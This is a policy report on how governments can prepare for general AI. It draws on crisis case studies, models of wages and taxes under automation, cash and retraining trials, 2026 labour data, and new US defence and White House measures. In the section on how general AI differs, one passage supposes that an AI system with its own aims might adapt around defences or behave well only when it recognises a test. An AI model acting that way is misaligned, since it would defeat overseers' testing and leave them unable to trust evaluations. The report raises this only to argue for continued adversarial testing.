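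*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis might lead governments to cooperate on AI. The researchers used published research and interviews to study the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19. In the first two crises, governments relied mainly on institutions they already had. New bodies and rules came mostly afterwards.

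Before the financial crisis, banks and regulators failed to stop the growth of bad mortgage lending. The collapse wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value. Central banks and finance ministries could still act quickly because they had legal powers, trained staff and a shared understanding of how panic spreads between banks. They lent to banks, guaranteed deposits and debts, and bought stakes in failing firms. The G20, an existing group of large economies, became the main forum for coordination. Governments also turned an existing forum of regulators into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on tougher capital requirements for banks.

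Under the new rules, regulators score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Automatic triggers like this can therefore work where regulators can measure the danger reasonably well and the response is not too drastic, though for AI the first condition is harder to meet than the second.

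WannaCry, a smaller emergency, was a malicious program that locked the files on a computer and demanded payment to release them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, but many organisations had not installed it.

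Private security firms and Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre led the first response. They shared information well through informal contacts, but some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering an internet domain name. Nobody had planned for this, so luck clearly played a part. Installing a free update beforehand would have been the most useful preparation.

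Existing institutions are not always enough. The World Health Organization already existed when Covid-19 arrived, but it could not enforce its advice, and governments mostly acted separately. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easiest when a crisis hurts all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, and people already trust experts in the field. An AI accident that helped one country at another's expense would meet few of these conditions.

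They recommend drafting agreements in advance and keeping them until politicians are ready to sign. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, existed years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This is encouraging for people drafting AI treaties today, although three crises and one environmental agreement are a small basis for a general rule. The analysis also focuses more on how governments can use a disaster than on how they can prevent one. A draft treaty will not be much use if the first serious AI disaster is too large to recover from.

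### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to act before the disaster. In 1933, after fleeing the Nazis to England, he began to wonder whether a chain reaction could release the energy in atomic nuclei. He patented the idea in 1934, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart quotes his complaint that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the particular reactions he had in mind.

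In January 1939, Szilard learned of the discovery of uranium fission, which made a chain reaction much more plausible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. Fermi eventually agreed to delay publication, and Szilard's friends won support from physicists and journals in the United States and Britain.

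The plan still depended on the French team led by Frédéric Joliot, which was running its own experiments. The French believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon. They had also read a news release wrongly reporting that Americans had already published the crucial result. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and prompted official research in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

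Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi's team had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen but never got enough of it. By that summer, American physicists had set up a committee to screen all papers on fission, without help from the government.

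Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, studied the same episode for the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's summary of the findings in *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

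Szilard foresaw the technology remarkably well but had much less influence over it. His 1934 patent came 11 years before the first nuclear weapon, but according to MIRI it neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. The steps that may have helped came in 1940, when physicists knew which measurements were dangerous and the war had made secrecy acceptable.

### The Asilomar conference

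In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might create new diseases, for example by making a common gut bacterium cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments, and everyone did. Researchers then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to continue. They proposed stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments and ruled out some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

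The main drawback of the Asilomar precautions was that they delayed promising research, and the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this. Berg later called the guidelines "remarkably effective", according to Quartz. People did follow them, but the dangers were too small to show how well the guidelines would have worked against a serious one.

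To show how much this could matter, Grace imagines a dangerous organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions remove half the harm if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the end by about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation. Many preparations for AI could have the same weakness, because making accidents rarer helps much less when people cannot survive the first one.

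The conference had one benefit that did not depend on the feared organisms. It improved general laboratory safety when researchers from other fields were handling microbes without proper training. But the scientists had a strong interest in continuing their work and avoiding outside regulation, and they tended to think their own experiments were safer than other people's. AI companies that assess their own models have a similar conflict of interest, with much more money at stake.

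### Crediting a disaster that did not happen

General capacity, such as central banks, cybersecurity experts and safer laboratories, helped with problems that nobody had predicted in detail, while Britain's narrower influenza plan did not. The year 2000 repairs were also narrow, but they worked because engineers knew exactly what would go wrong and when. A planner who knows less has more reason to invest in people and systems that can do several jobs.

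It is much harder to say what any of this achieved. The benefit of a preparation is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that did happen, and we can observe only the second. The quiet New Year's Day in 2000 could have resulted from successful repairs or from an exaggerated threat. A preparation can also be sensible if the danger never appears. If a government prepares for ten unrelated dangers that each have a 10% chance of occurring, there is about a 35% chance that none will occur and all ten preparations will look wasted.

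Politicians have a weak incentive to prepare for disasters, because voters notice the cost of preparing but rarely notice the disasters it prevents. Governments have often made their largest reforms after a catastrophe, as the Dutch did after the flood of 1953.

Planners can reduce the problem by arranging a comparison beforehand. In 1999 a bank could have kept an unrepaired copy of its software on an isolated computer, set the clock forward and counted the failures. A government that pays to protect power stations against AI-enabled attacks could have testers attack copies of the old and new systems. A treaty cannot be tested this way, but officials can at least record in advance what they expect it to prevent.

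### How general AI differs

The year 2000 problem was unusually easy to manage because it had a fixed date. Nobody could postpone the deadline, everyone could tell whether the work was on schedule, and the spending stopped soon afterwards. Preparations for general AI may have to last for decades, and Britain's pandemic strategy shows the danger of letting a plan go out of date.

General AI also has no earlier instance to learn from. Doctors had seen pandemics and central bankers had seen bank failures, yet both groups still made serious mistakes. The Szilard and Asilomar cases are closer because they concerned things that had never happened. Serious scientists disagreed in both cases, and Szilard's fears turned out to be justified while most of those at Asilomar did not. Physicists in 1939 could at least measure how many neutrons a fission released, but nobody has found a comparable quantity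 that would show whether general AI will be dangerous.

Neither case offers much support for very early action. Grace found little sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for risks more than fifteen years away, because the experiments they feared were already possible. Szilard did start early, but his first steps achieved little. This is some evidence against detailed plans for dangers still decades off. It is weaker evidence against starting slow work on institutions, which neither Szilard nor the biologists attempted so far ahead.

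Coordination may also be harder now. The field that met at Asilomar was small, and one public agency paid for most of the research, so it could make safety a condition of its grants. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, and no single funder has similar influence over all of them.

The last difference is that the threat may respond to the preparations. A date error stays the same until somebody fixes it, and a virus evolves but can't plan around a defence. People who use AI to attack a bank or a power grid can study its defences and try something else. An AI system with aims of its own might do the same, or behave well whenever it recognises a test. A defence that worked last year could then fail without any visible change in the system it protects, so governments would have to keep paying skilled people to test defences by attacking them.

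## Preparing incomes, jobs and public finances: models, trials and labour data

No country has ever automated most of its work, so economists have to use models to study what would happen to wages if one did. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built a model in which wages can rise for years and then collapse. They define AGI strictly, as AI that can perform every task people can.

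### Why wages could rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh break all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computing power, and only people can do the rest.

The tasks depend on one another, much as a restaurant with plenty of cooks still needs waiters. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the others and output rises, which pushes wages up. But crowding workers into fewer tasks also pushes wages down. Wages rise early on, then fall later as the second effect outweighs the first.

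Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and *L* the amount of labour. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

$$\frac{K}{L}>\frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

Once this condition fails, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do. A unit of labour then earns only as much as a unit of capital.

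A small example shows the pattern. Suppose there are four units of capital and one of labour, productivity is 1, and tasks are moderately hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use in their simulations). Output *Y* and the wage *w* are then

$$Y=\frac{1}{\Phi^2/4+(1-\Phi)^2},\qquad w=\big[(1-\Phi)\,Y\big]^2$$

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Wages as a share of output |
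|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |

In the model, wages more than double and then return to where they started, while output never falls. Wages drop more sharply when there is more capital and tasks are harder to substitute. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. A labour ministry relying on wage figures in that economy would have little warning of the fall.

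### The race between automation and investment

The example holds capital fixed, but automation makes investment more profitable, so people build more machines. The extra capital helps workers by making the tasks only humans can do more valuable. If capital doubles to eight units while the share of tasks machines can do rises from 60% to 80%, the wage ends at 2.78, compared with 1 if capital stays fixed. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. But if machines can do every task, the wage in this example is 1 however much capital there is.

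Korinek and Suh also simulate how the speed of automation affects wages when there are always some tasks that machines can't yet do. With the values they use, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, investment starts to fall behind automation. Above 18% a year, it falls so far behind that wages collapse, even though there are still tasks only people can do.

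Two of the four simulated scenarios end in AGI, with dates based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that it could be five to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
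| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but never all of them | They collapse early and start growing again around year nine |

The last two scenarios are hard for a government to plan for because they look much alike at first. In year four, wages have collapsed in both, but workers need support for perhaps five more years in one and permanently in the other. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios for a wider audience, traces their differences to how complex human tasks are and how fast AI progresses. Nobody has measured the complexity of those tasks, and forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress.

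### What drives the result

The model's numbers are much less reliable than its logic. The 18% threshold, for example, assumes that a unit of capital can produce half a unit of output a year once machines do everything. If it produced 0.3 units, the formula would give a threshold of 8%.

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage after a collapse is about 64% below its initial level. In the model, everyone still has a job at that wage. Real countries have minimum wages, and people may refuse work that pays about a third of what they used to earn, so the collapse would probably cause some unemployment as well as lower wages.

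The model also treats the population as one household that owns all the capital. That household becomes much richer, because its investment income grows far more than its wages shrink. In a real country, people with only a salary would lose even as those with large share portfolios gained. Whether general AI makes most people poorer therefore depends a great deal on who owns the capital.

Korinek and Suh test several other assumptions. If some resource such as minerals cannot expand, labour loses its scarcity after about 25 years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, all incomes rise, including wages. Wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough work for people, such as that of priests and judges. Slowing automation can also help workers, but the country gives up a growing share of its output.

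Economists who expect people to keep inventing new kinds of work will find the model too gloomy. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the answer. If machines can already do every part of a new job, it will not employ people for long. Their argument seems right for AI that can do all tasks, but much less certain for AI that can do 80% of them.

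### A treasury that taxes wages

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social insurance contributions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* warns that widespread job losses could hurt tax systems that rely mainly on payrolls.

In the earlier example, suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. When machines can do 60% of tasks, its revenue is 0.98, or about 25% of output. When they can do 80%, output is a quarter higher, but revenue falls to 0.90, or 18% of output, just as more people need help.

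If the government raised its tax on capital income to about 44%, it could keep its revenue at 0.98 and replace all the take-home pay that workers had lost. The owners of capital would still have 2.2 after tax, compared with 1.2 before. They would receive the whole gain from automation, and nobody else would be worse off.

This works only if the government can collect the tax. If half of the capital income went to foreign owners it could not tax, it would have to tax the rest at 89%. High rates might also discourage the investment that makes everyone richer. The main problem for the middle powers discussed earlier is jurisdiction, because they cannot easily tax foreign AI companies.

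The most detailed official-style projections cover changes far milder than general AI in Korinek and Suh's model, even in the most disruptive scenario. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the US federal budget over 30 years. In the mildest, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the most disruptive, AI raises productivity growth by one point, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

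In the mildest scenario, federal debt after 30 years is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in the official projection, in which it rises from 101% to 175% of GDP. Higher revenue accounts for only two of those points. Thirty come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, for example because the pensions of people already retired rise with prices and not with wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this, and say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". A finance ministry that expects growth from AI to pay for its preparations should check how much of the expected money depends on spending falling behind the economy.

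### The main measures and how long they take

Brookings lists proposals ranging from better unemployment insurance to taxes on companies' use of AI and public investment funds. The lead times below are rough judgements, and each assumes the legislature agrees.

| Measure | How it works | Lead time | When it stops working well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded unemployment benefit | Pays people more, or for longer, after they lose a job | Weeks for a flat payment, two to five years for better systems | Few people find another job |
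| Wage insurance | Pays part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job | One to three years | Wages fall for nearly everyone |
| Retraining | Prepares people for a different occupation | One to five years | Machines learn the new occupation too |
| Cash transfers | Pay everyone, or everyone on a low income | Two to five years | Tax revenue runs short |
| Public investment fund | Buys shares and pays out or spends the returns | Decades, if the government has to save up | Its holdings miss the companies that profit |
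| Higher taxes on capital | Collect more from profits, dividends and gains | One to five years, longer with a treaty | Owners move their assets abroad |
| Tax on computing | Adds a charge to each use of an AI model | One to three years | Users run models on their own machines |

In March 2020, the US Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who lost their jobs to the pandemic, but many state computer systems were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's past pay. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Many low-paid workers received more than they had earned, and many well-paid workers received much less. If AI mainly replaces office workers, a similar flat payment would leave many more people with much less than they had earned.

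If someone loses a job that paid $80,000 and takes one that pays $50,000, wage insurance that covers half the loss pays them $15,000 a year for a limited time. This gives people a reason to accept a new job quickly. Litan has worked out the costs of a related scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Such insurance depends on most people not claiming at once. After the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, covering half of every worker's loss would cost nearly as much as all the remaining wages.

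The tax on computing is a newer idea. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, which sellers would add at the point of sale. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and companies already bill by the token.) Like a sales tax, it could reach foreign developers through their local customers, which a tax on profits often cannot. The paper also argues that governments could enforce the surcharge through existing arrangements for overseeing AI computing.

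The rate would be hard to set, however, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. Suppose a worker paid $6 in tax on a job that a model can now do for $1. A 10% surcharge would raise 10 cents now and perhaps one cent a year later. A fixed charge per token would avoid this decline, but it would soon be many times the price of the service. Either way, the tax would apply equally to a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and a firm that uses it to dismiss its clerks.

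### Policies that hold up across scenarios

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, evaluates eleven policies by four criteria: how far each supports people's agency and democratic power, how well it protects their welfare, whether it would last across different economic scenarios, and whether a government could carry it out. The first criterion is unusual in economics, but it matters because two policies can give people the same income and very different amounts of power.

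A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy with practically no human labour. It recommends phasing in measures, starting from a negative income tax with some support for particular industries, as the strategy with the least regret. An automated multi-agent system produced the ratings, so they are a way of organising opinions about the policies, not evidence of their effects.

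The case for a negative income tax can stand without those ratings. The government guarantees an income *G* and reduces the payment as a person earns more:

$$\text{payment}=\max(0,\;G-t\times\text{earnings})$$

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction rate *t* of 40%, someone with no earnings receives $12,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives $4,000, and payments stop at $30,000. Nobody has to decide whether AI caused a job loss or whether the loss is permanent, and if general AI never arrives, the scheme is still an ordinary anti-poverty programme.

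Payments under a negative income tax rise automatically as earnings fall, but the funding does not. In a group of 100 people who each earn $40,000, if five lose all their earnings, the scheme costs $60,000, which is under 2% of the wages of the other 95. If 50 lose them, it costs $600,000, or 30% of the remaining wages, and those 50 still live on less than a third of their old income. A negative income tax that is meant to keep working under general AI needs a source of revenue other than wages.

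Anthropic has sorted policy ideas in a similar way, with one group intended for nearly all scenarios, including those in which AI does little harm to the labour market. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both sell the technology whose effects these policies are supposed to cushion, so outside economists should check the companies' choices, particularly on taxes the companies would have to pay.

Matt Bruenig, who writes about welfare policy, thinks much of the search for new policies is unnecessary. The introduction to *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) points out that most Americans at any given time do not have a job, because they are children, retired, ill or caring for someone. Bruenig argues that countries already know how to support them, and that more productive technology should make this easier. This is a good answer to people who think mass unemployment would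 be an entirely new problem. It is less reassuring about the transition, since present welfare states depend on workers' taxes.

### Paying people or making them owners

Politicians could also stop the payments. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that would produce most of the income.

A basic income gives citizens the least influence over companies, since they receive cash and can affect companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. With a publicly owned fund, the state is also a shareholder, so it keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to pay for public services. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly and might not be allowed to sell them. Trammell and Ho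 even consider giving citizens devices that could switch off machines they own, which would work rather like a strike. They admit this sounds cartoonish and mean it mainly as an illustration.

These proposals respond to a worry that people may lose the power that protects their benefits if nobody needs their labour. On this view, democracy and welfare states grew up when elites needed workers, who could organise and strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labour is not in demand. But those groups have relatives, and often votes, in a society where most families still work, so it is hard to know how far their experience applies to one where few do.

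Ownership takes longer to prepare than any other measure here. To pay out 5% of GDP every year from a 4% return, a government fund has to be worth 125% of GDP. If the government saves 2% of GDP a year and the fund's return is two percentage points higher than economic growth, reaching that size takes about 41 years, so a fund started in 2027 would be ready in 2068.

A smaller fund could still be useful sooner. If AI greatly raises the value of companies, shares bought beforehand rise too, so the fund grows most when people need it most. If general AI does not arrive, the country still owns some ordinary investments. The main risk is that the profits go to a few companies that the fund doesn't own, which is a reason to buy shares widely, including abroad.

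### Trials of cash and retraining

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial of unconditional cash. It randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people on the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were about two percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, or roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar they received.

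These effects are modest but not trivial. People mostly kept working, which is evidence against the fear that cash makes everyone give up their job. The trial also suggests that cash doesn't let people train for much better jobs, at least within three years.

Results for retraining vary widely. A US government evaluation, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), randomly assigned more than 30,000 jobseekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. Individual help from staff raised earnings, but access to training money showed little sign of raising them further within 30 months. Some people without access to this funding found training elsewhere, which makes any benefit harder to detect.

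Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done much better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed four randomised trials, the two largest with about 2,500 people each, and found that earnings rose by roughly an eighth to a third. These programmes screened their applicants and worked closely with employers. A government could work with employers in the same way, but could not screen out most of the people whose jobs had disappeared.

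### What a trial in a working labour market can show

A retraining trial measures how much better trained people do than similar people without training. If there are few vacancies, both groups may stay unemployed, so even a good course may appear to have no effect. Trained people may also take jobs that others would have had. This matters little when a programme trains a few hundred people in a large city, but a great deal when a country retrains millions.

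Training also needs time to pay off. A course that costs $20,000 and raises earnings by $5,000 a year takes four years to recover its cost. If AI can do the new job after two years, the course will have recovered only half its cost. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) therefore plans for the possibility that AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, and argues that the main task would then be to share the gains widely.

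Cash trials are too small to show how a national programme would affect taxes, rents or wages. OpenResearch paid its 1,000 recipients a total of $12 million a year. The same payment to every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP. Recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, so most had good reason to keep working.

The results would also mean something different. A fall of 1.3 hours in weekly work is a drawback when firms need workers, but it would hardly be one if most labour were replaceable, and it might even leave more work for others. It would matter more whether people stay healthy and find something worthwhile to do when almost nobody around them has a job, which a trial cannot show if its participants live among working neighbours.

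Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announces $200 million for research trials and evaluations of promising policies. Some of that money could fund better trials in towns that have just lost their main employer, paying all residents in some towns and none in others. These trials would still not reproduce the effects of general AI, because people could move away to find work, but they would come closer than a trial in a growing city. Governments can also test how quickly they can find and pay a million people, and those results would be useful however AI develops.

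### Signposts in the 2026 labour data

To follow Sarma and colleagues' advice and base economic measures on observed effects, officials need data that shows those effects early. The most closely watched American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many tasks language models could help with or take over.

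The sample shows no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

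Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs.

A further objection, from The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, is that the decline began immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when companies had barely worked out how to use it, so something else probably started it. This is persuasive about 2023 but less so about later years. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs. An overview from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that others have found similar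 effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

Hiring data can show that firms are taking on fewer young people some time before total employment falls noticeably. If a fifth of a firm's junior staff leave each year and the firm cuts its hiring by a quarter, it has only 5% fewer junior staff after a year.

Officials looking for the same signal in their own country should compare young people's employment in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. If it fell in both, a weak economy or another change that hurts all young workers would explain the drop better than AI. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew in the less exposed jobs, which counts against such explanations.

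A ministry that tracks only wages or only employment could miss AI's effects, because economists disagree about which will change first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted through employment rather than basic pay. Imas, summarising work with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, expects AI's impact to appear in wages before employment.

None of these figures yet justifies paying for a permanent replacement for wages, but they do justify finishing the payment systems and monitoring whether the gap spreads to experienced workers, who cannot wait out a bad hiring year as easily as graduates can. Finance ministries should also watch the share of national income that goes to wages, because tax revenue depends on it. In the small example at the start, that share falls from 90% to 64% while the wage itself is still rising.

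## What governments and international bodies have set up

Governments have so far done much more to prepare for dangerous AI systems than for lost wages and shrinking tax revenue. Most of the new bodies and laws deal with military planning, cyberattacks or accidents at AI companies, and few official documents mention general AI. Announcements are also easy to mistake for preparation, because a government can name a committee in a day, but the committee may have no staff, money or legal powers, or may never meet.

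### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The clearest legal duty to plan for general AI is in American defence law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. An earlier bill in the US Senate (2025) had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, and the committee's tasks in the final law still include general AI.

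The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command, leads the committee with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy heads of the armed services also belong, as do the officials in charge of research, intelligence, the budget and buying equipment. The members are senior enough to get things done across the department, but they presumably have little time to study AI themselves.

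The law gives them six tasks:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI.
- Analyse how the technologies that could lead to AGI may develop over several time horizons.
- Assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI.
- Study how advanced AI would affect military operations and the people who command them.
- Draw up a strategy for using such AI, with ways for people to override it, an estimate of the money and staff it requires, and measurable goals.
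- Analyse the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defences against it.

The second task is sensible because it lets the committee plan for AGI arriving early or late without agreeing on a date. But the law doesn't define AGI, so DefenseScoop's article *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people's cognitive abilities in any task. The committee could choose a much less demanding definition, which would change its conclusions about timing.

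Section 1535 gives the committee no budget of its own and no power over AI companies. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The law that created the committee expires on 31 December 2027. Major military equipment can take ten years or more to acquire, so other officials will have to carry out most of what the committee recommends.

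In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks suggested questions for the committee in a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The letter is mostly about China. Banks asked how well the United States can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, and whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead. He also asked whether American intelligence would notice a secret data centre from its power use, cooling or supply of chips. He wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow and that the department should prepare for both. These are good questions for a defence department, but a committee that answered only these would learn little about controlling its own AI systems.

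### Whether the committee has met

The committee must meet at least once every three months. If the Pentagon set it up on time, it should have met at least twice by early December 2026. There appears to be no public record of a meeting, or of the Pentagon setting up the committee.

Some work may have happened in private. Defence officials often meet without telling the public, and the private staff briefing that Banks requested within 60 days may have taken place. The January report will be the first thing the law requires the department to publish. A late or very thin report would be better evidence of neglect than the present silence.

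An older Pentagon body, the Responsible AI Working Council, gives some reason for concern. It has been the department's main group for coordinating work on safe and trustworthy AI since 2021. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises an October report on the council by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said they had been busy with other priorities. Four parts of the department told the auditors that working together would have helped to solve problems they ran into during the gap. The council also had no charter setting out who was responsible for what.

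The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also understaffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department accepted both of the auditors' recommendations. The new committee at least has a legal duty to meet and a deadline, so Congress can more easily notice if it stops meeting.

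A proposed amendment in the US House of Representatives (2026) would go further by having the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study and prepare for the effects of general AI on national security. A permanent team would suit this work better than a committee of busy people. But the same officer is responsible for the office with seven empty posts, so a new duty without new staff might achieve little.

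### Voluntary arrangements with American developers

The White House has relied mainly on cooperation with AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

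A month is long enough to find and fix some software flaws, but not to replace old equipment in a power station. The access is also voluntary, so a developer rushing to release a model before a competitor may not grant it. The order sets firmer requirements for the government's own agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks and deadlines, which include prioritising the security of defence computer systems within 30 days.

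A second order followed on 29 September, along with an agreement between the White House and AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), six frontier developers are taking part, and the government may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body could move faster than Congress and would know the technology well, but companies would be writing their own rules, so outsiders would need some way to check the results.

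Trump then announced a task force to coordinate AI policy, as ABC News reports in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Its name follows an order telling the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Readers of future American government documents will have to work out whether the term refers to such a system or an ordinary chatbot. They will learn almost nothing about planning for superintelligence by counting the official documents that mention it.

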